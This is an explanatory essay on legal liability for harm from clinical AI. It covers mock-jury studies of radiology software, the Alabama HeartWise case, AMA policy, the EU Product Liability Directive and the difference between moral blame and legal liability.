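In half of the cases the patient recovers, so she has no injury to sue over. In the other half, the doctor's risk of liability depends on the dose the patient received, not on what the model recommended. The full dose is standard care, so giving it protects the doctor even when it makes the patient bleed. A doctor who wanted only to avoid lawsuits would therefore use the model to confirm standard care and ignore it otherwise. That doctor's patients would not benefit from the model, even if it can identify those who need less of the drug.

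Two of the entries could change as doctors come to rely on AI. If following a good model becomes standard care, a doctor who reduces a dose on its advice gains legal protection, and one who ignores its advice may lose some. The first change will probably come sooner, because many American courts protect a doctor who does what a respectable minority of the profession does. That rule would protect doctors who work without AI for years after most of their colleagues have adopted it.

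The grid works less well for diagnosis, because there is no "standard diagnosis" to default to. The standard of care concerns which possibilities a competent doctor would rule out, and a model's suggestion can change which ones those are. A doctor might reasonably not think of a blood clot in a patient with no operation and no sore calf. Once a model has suggested a clot and a quick test is available, ignoring the suggestion is harder to defend.

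### Whether jurors agree with the grid

Jurors may not apply the law as scholars expect. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on 2,000 US adults, and Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's software about her chemotherapy. The versions differed in whether the software recommended a standard or a nonstandard dose and whether the doctor accepted the advice, but the treatment harmed her in all of them. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

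| | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

US adults gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice and provided nonstandard care, which fits the traditional view that departing from standard care should count against a doctor. Contrary to that view, they rated the doctor who accepted nonstandard advice slightly above the one who rejected it and gave the usual dose. A recommendation from the software seems to partly protect a doctor who departs from standard care.

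Tacconelli and colleagues describe accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as statistically equivalent in all three groups. That is convincing for US adults, where the plausible gap is small. For German physicians, the gap could be as large as 0.67 points in favour of accepting, nearly as large as the 0.72-point gap for standard advice that the study treats as real. German courts choose their experts from among physicians, so physicians' leanings matter most there.

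The average rating was above the midpoint in every version, so the typical participant found even the lowest-rated decision defensible. They also heard no expert witnesses and did not have to reach agreement with eleven other jurors.

### When the software saw what the radiologist missed

The best-known mock-jury experiments, published by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues in *NEJM AI* in 2025, concern software that marks abnormalities on scans, not language models. A mark on an image is much simpler advice than a page of reasoning. One group of 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and another group of 682 read about one who missed a lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient.

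| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist had overruled a correct flag, the figure was about 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and 13 higher for the cancer than with no AI. When the software had also missed the abnormality, the radiologist did about as well as with no AI.

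Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the radiologist a great deal in the bleed case. In the cancer case, the differences were 6 and 7 points, which could easily be due to chance with about 136 people in each version. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and sympathise more with the radiologist when reminded that it errs. The participants may also have reasoned well. If half of the AI's flags are false, dismissing one is not obviously careless, and if a tool that is rarely wrong when it calls a scan clear also missed the bleed, the bleed was probably hard to see.

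That second inference is riskier than it looks, because software can miss many bleeds and still have a low error rate among the scans it clears. If 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed and the software flags 20 scans, half of them wrongly, it finds ten bleeds and misses ten. Of the 980 scans it clears, 10, or about 1%, are abnormal. Both error rates in the experiment are therefore compatible with a tool that misses half of all bleeds. A defence lawyer would cite the 1%, and the patient's lawyer would have to explain that it doesn't show what share of bleeds the software misses.

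A jury also sees an unrepresentative case. Suppose the software raises 500 false flags and 500 true ones, and a radiologist dismisses 490 of the false flags and five of the true ones. About 99% of those dismissals are right, but only the five mistakes can lead to a lawsuit.

In a follow-up in *Nature Health*, the team tested whether the radiologist's working method matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes 282 participants who read about a missed bleed that the software had flagged. The harm was serious: the patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC (2026). In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the software's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% found that the first radiologist had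 failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the second. (Penn State calls the first group "almost 50%" more likely to side against the radiologist, but its own figures give about 40%.)

Both radiologists missed the same bleed and overruled the same correct flag, so the second reading did not help the patient, but it did show that the radiologist who did it had taken care. A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before consulting a model might gain similar credit, though nobody seems to have tested this with text-based diagnoses.

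### Blamed either way

Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors, describes the resulting dilemma in a paper that Phillips discusses. Doctors may face a negligence claim if they reject a model's good advice, and if they follow bad advice they risk becoming a "liability sink", the obvious target for damages over software they don't control and may barely understand.

In the experiments, jurors were considerably harsher when a radiologist had overruled a correct flag, but agreeing with software that had missed the abnormality did not clearly change their verdicts. This difference suggests that radiologists who worry about lawsuits have a reason to defer to every flag. Baird makes this point in the Penn State article and adds that patients then suffer anxiety and needless tests. Fear of lawsuits, like automation bias, thus encourages doctors to defer, and a hospital's lawyers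 may advise them to do so even if the hospital trains them to question the software.

Records make the problem worse. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the software's findings permanently with the images, so a dismissed flag stays available as evidence. The same paper cites a European survey of radiologists in which 41% expected the radiologist to carry legal responsibility for an AI system's harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

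A reasoning model leaves a longer record than software that only flags a finding on a scan. It might list eight possible diagnoses for a breathless patient, and no doctor can investigate all eight in everyone. If the doctor misses the diagnosis, a lawyer will often find it in the log, because such lists usually contain the right answer. Nobody has tested whether jurors would treat the sixth item on a list like a flag on a scan. They probably should not, because listing a diagnosis as possible is not the same as warning the doctor about it, but a good expert witness would need to explain the difference.

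A short note explaining why the doctor disagreed with the model could help. A jury could see from "Clot considered, no recent surgery, normal oxygen" what the doctor knew at the time, and also that the doctor never learned about the patient's knee operation.

### The Alabama heart-screening case

A case from before reasoning models shows how a contract can affect who answers for an error. In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, who was 29, went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, because a congenital heart defect had killed his father. The clinic offered up to 31 tests under licence from a Texas company, HeartWise. Clinic staff took the measurements, and HeartWise entered them into its software, which labelled each result normal or abnormal. It labelled Sampson's heart ultrasound normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him in September that he was healthy. He died 17 days later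 of a congenital heart condition different from his father's.

His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and the two doctors who owned it. The court ruled for all of them before trial, and she appealed. In 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court upheld that ruling on her negligence claim against HeartWise (*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, on Justia). The licence required HeartWise to provide the software, enter the data correctly and return a report. The doctors were responsible for interpreting the report, diagnosing the patient and deciding on a referral, and the failures she complained of were in those tasks.

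Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, says that the developer escaped liability because the licence left final decisions to doctors. But the court also pointed out that the patient had not alleged faulty data entry or inaccurate software, and had no expert evidence of either. Her own cardiologist said that HeartWise was not at fault, and blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a screening programme built for people in their fifties. A patient with evidence that the software itself was wrong might have got further despite the licence.

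The court also revived her fraud claim, because she had enough evidence that her husband relied on the promotion of HeartWise's tests on its website. It revived her negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors because they had never asked the trial court to dismiss those claims. The court sent much of the case back without deciding who was to blame for Sampson's death.

The fraud claim may be the more useful precedent for AI companies. Even if a licence leaves every decision to doctors, an advertisement that promises to find heart disease gives patients a separate reason to sue. Companies take a similar risk when they advertise how often their AI agrees with doctors but disclaim responsibility in their terms.

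Most contracts affect who ends up paying rather than whom the patient can sue. An *indemnification clause*, for example, may require a hospital to cover the software company's losses if a patient sues the company. Mello advised hospitals in 2024 to bargain over such terms while many companies were competing for their business. A large hospital can do this, but a doctor who accepts the standard terms of a free app probably can't.

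### Who should pay

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants liability to move away from physicians. Its governance framework of October 13, 2026 assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, as Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA published a second framework later that month, which splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and criticises indemnification clauses.

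On November 9, the association's delegates went further and called for laws to protect physicians who use AI as intended and those who decline to use a tool or follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. They want makers and vendors to be held responsible for defective products and to carry enough insurance. They also want any institution that requires doctors to use a particular product to be held responsible for harm caused by the product's errors. Nashville Medical News describes an earlier policy with a similar demand, that whoever mandates an AI tool must take on all applicable liability.

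The easiest demand to defend is protection for doctors who are required to use a tool, since they should not carry the risk of a bad tool they did not choose. Protection for declining a model's advice is harder to justify because it could leave a patient with nobody to sue. Suppose a model correctly suggests that a woman has a clot, and her doctor ignores it. The software had no defect, and the hospital did nothing wrong if it left use of the software optional. If the law also gave the doctor broad protection, she could not recover compensation from anyone. A narrower law could bar her from using the ignored advice as proof of negligence but still let her argue that her symptoms alone called for a scan.

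Hospitals would generally prefer to leave monitoring to developers and vendors, who have better access to the model. But hospitals choose the tool, decide which notes it receives and set how many outputs each doctor must review. For now, hospitals and doctors carry most of the risk. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, quotes Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI describing a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and answer for them. California's new laws hold hospitals and clinics responsible as well as developers, according to Pitts and Hennessy (2026), in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*.

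Device makers have concentrated on regulation. Their trade group, AdvaMed, opposes monitoring rules that add work regardless of a product's risk. On liability, vendors can rely on the traditional view that decision support software is the doctor's instrument, as the radiologist Jonathan Mezrich explains in Health Imaging. They can also argue that open-ended liability would raise the price of useful tools or keep them off the market. But unlike a scalpel, this software suggests what to do. Buyers will rely on a product's judgement when it is sold for that purpose, and only the maker can correct that judgement for everyone at once.

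Price and the law professor Glenn Cohen favour making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries on their premises, including those involving AI, because the same model can perform well in one hospital and badly in the next, and only the hospital can check. They would shift liability to a developer that withholds the information a hospital needs to monitor a tool. Hospital liability would spare patients from working out which of several parties made the mistake. But small clinics can't test a model properly, so they might avoid AI altogether, or a single claim might bankrupt them. The approach also fits poorly with free services like ChatGPT for Clinicians, which doctors can use without their hospital choosing them or knowing about it.

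Others would split liability among the developer, health system and clinician. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* argues that they should share it because harm is rarely one party's fault, and cites a World Health Organization survey in which only four European countries had standards on who is liable for an AI system's errors. Although this division is fair in principle, an injured patient may face three defendants who blame each other, and have to pay for an expert witness for each.

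### When no clinician is involved

If the woman asks ChatGPT and gets the answer that stress is the likely cause, most of these claims are unavailable because no doctor has treated her and no hospital has chosen the tool. She can still bring a claim against the developer for ordinary negligence or a defective product.

US courts have begun to let such claims proceed. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot her teenage son had used before his suicide. The judge allowed the claims only where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. The case was not about medical advice, and the ruling did not decide whether the company was liable. Martin Hilbert, a professor who studies algorithms in society, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what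 their AI systems do.

Causation could still defeat the woman's claim. She has to show that she would have gone to hospital if ChatGPT had not reassured her. A patient who would have stayed at home anyway because she couldn't afford a visit has a weak claim, even if the answer was terrible. The company could also point out that she never mentioned her knee. Her lawyer would reply that the chatbot should have asked, and could cite the evidence that models seldom do.

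European patients may soon find it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. The new EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. As adopted, it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Claims over earlier products stay under the old rules. The IT company Cognizant notes in *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) that firms that build AI into medical devices, apps or patient support programmes count as manufacturers.

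A patient still has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or causal link that the patient shows is likely, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The company cannot use its terms of service to escape liability to her. One promising defence relies on the directive's preamble, which states that information is not a product. The company might argue that a wrong diagnosis is only information, like a mistake in a medical e-book. The patient could reply that the software generated the diagnosis from what she typed, which no book does. Courts will have to decide which argument is stronger.

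Doctronic, by contrast, has malpractice insurance for the AI that renews prescriptions in Utah. Anderson sees this as a sign that technology companies may accept some liability, and told Newsweek's audience that Utah is considering shared liability. Insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient who wins can collect, which matters when the defendant is a young company, but it does not determine who is at fault.

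An insurer also has to put a price on the risk, and little data exists. If one renewal in 10,000 leads to a payout of $300,000, the expected cost is $30 per renewal. But at 1.2%, the highest rate of serious errors that 250 clean renewals would leave open, the cost would be $3,600 if every such error led to that payout:

0.012 × $300,000 = $3,600

The true rate is presumably far lower, since insurers would not otherwise sell the policy. But an insurer with so little evidence is partly guessing at the risk, and may exclude the riskiest drugs or require closer supervision. These restrictions could protect patients as well as the insurer.

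### Blame without liability, and liability without blame

A court can order someone to pay without finding that they deserve moral blame. Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame only if they had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. A clinician who relies on a model can fail to meet either condition.

Suppose a nurse has to review 40 replies to patients, drafted by a model, in an hour. The nurse has 90 seconds for each, but opening the chart takes two minutes. One draft tells a patient on a blood thinner that she can take ibuprofen, and the nurse approves it. It would be unfair to blame the nurse for missing the error, because checking every chart was impossible. The nurse might deserve some blame for never telling anyone that the workload was unsafe, if complaining was a realistic option. The manager who set the quota deserves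 more blame, having had the time to think about it and the power to change it. But the nurse is the easiest person to accuse, because the nurse's name is on the message.

Lacking the means to detect a model's mistake is a different problem from lacking the time. Suppose last year's note about anxiety led the model to suggest a panic attack, but its explanation left the note out. The doctor could not have discovered the note's influence by reading the explanation. They can be excused for not knowing why the model erred, but not for overlooking a sore calf that was in plain view. The doctor should be judged on whether they had a reasonable way to reach the right answer, even if they could not see the model's mistake.

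People apply such tests badly once they know how a case ended. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* distinguishes understandable misses from negligent ones, and quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to defend an understandable miss to jurors who can now see the lesion themselves. A model's correct answer in the log also makes the diagnosis look obvious in retrospect.

Liability, unlike blame, also depends on luck. If a doctor gives the reduced dose only because the model recommended it, without checking anything, the patient may recover or the clot may grow. The doctor is equally careless either way, but the patient can sue only if the clot grows. A malpractice claim requires an injury, so most carelessness never leads to one. To find that carelessness, a hospital has to review how doctors check advice, including in cases that turned out well.

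It can be right to make a company pay for harm even when it is not at fault. If a developer has tested its model thoroughly and a defect still injures a patient, strict product liability puts the cost on the business that profits from the product and can spread the loss over all its customers. Otherwise the patient, who is also blameless, would bear the whole loss.

Nobody can usefully blame the model itself. *Beyond the Exam* argues that before deploying autonomous AI in medicine, people should ask whether it can be held accountable as a physician can. At present it can't, because it has no licence to lose and no money to pay. Some people worry that this leaves no one responsible for harm if the clinician had no time, the hospital had no access to the model and the developer could not foresee the case. Often, though, someone had time to think earlier, when deciding to release the model,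 buy it or set the clinician's quota.

A clinician who could not have caught the error still has duties once it is discovered. The doctor should tell the woman what happened, including the part the model played, and report the error to the hospital and the developer so that they can look for other patients with the same problem. A doctor who keeps quiet is responsible for that choice, having had the time and the means to speak up.
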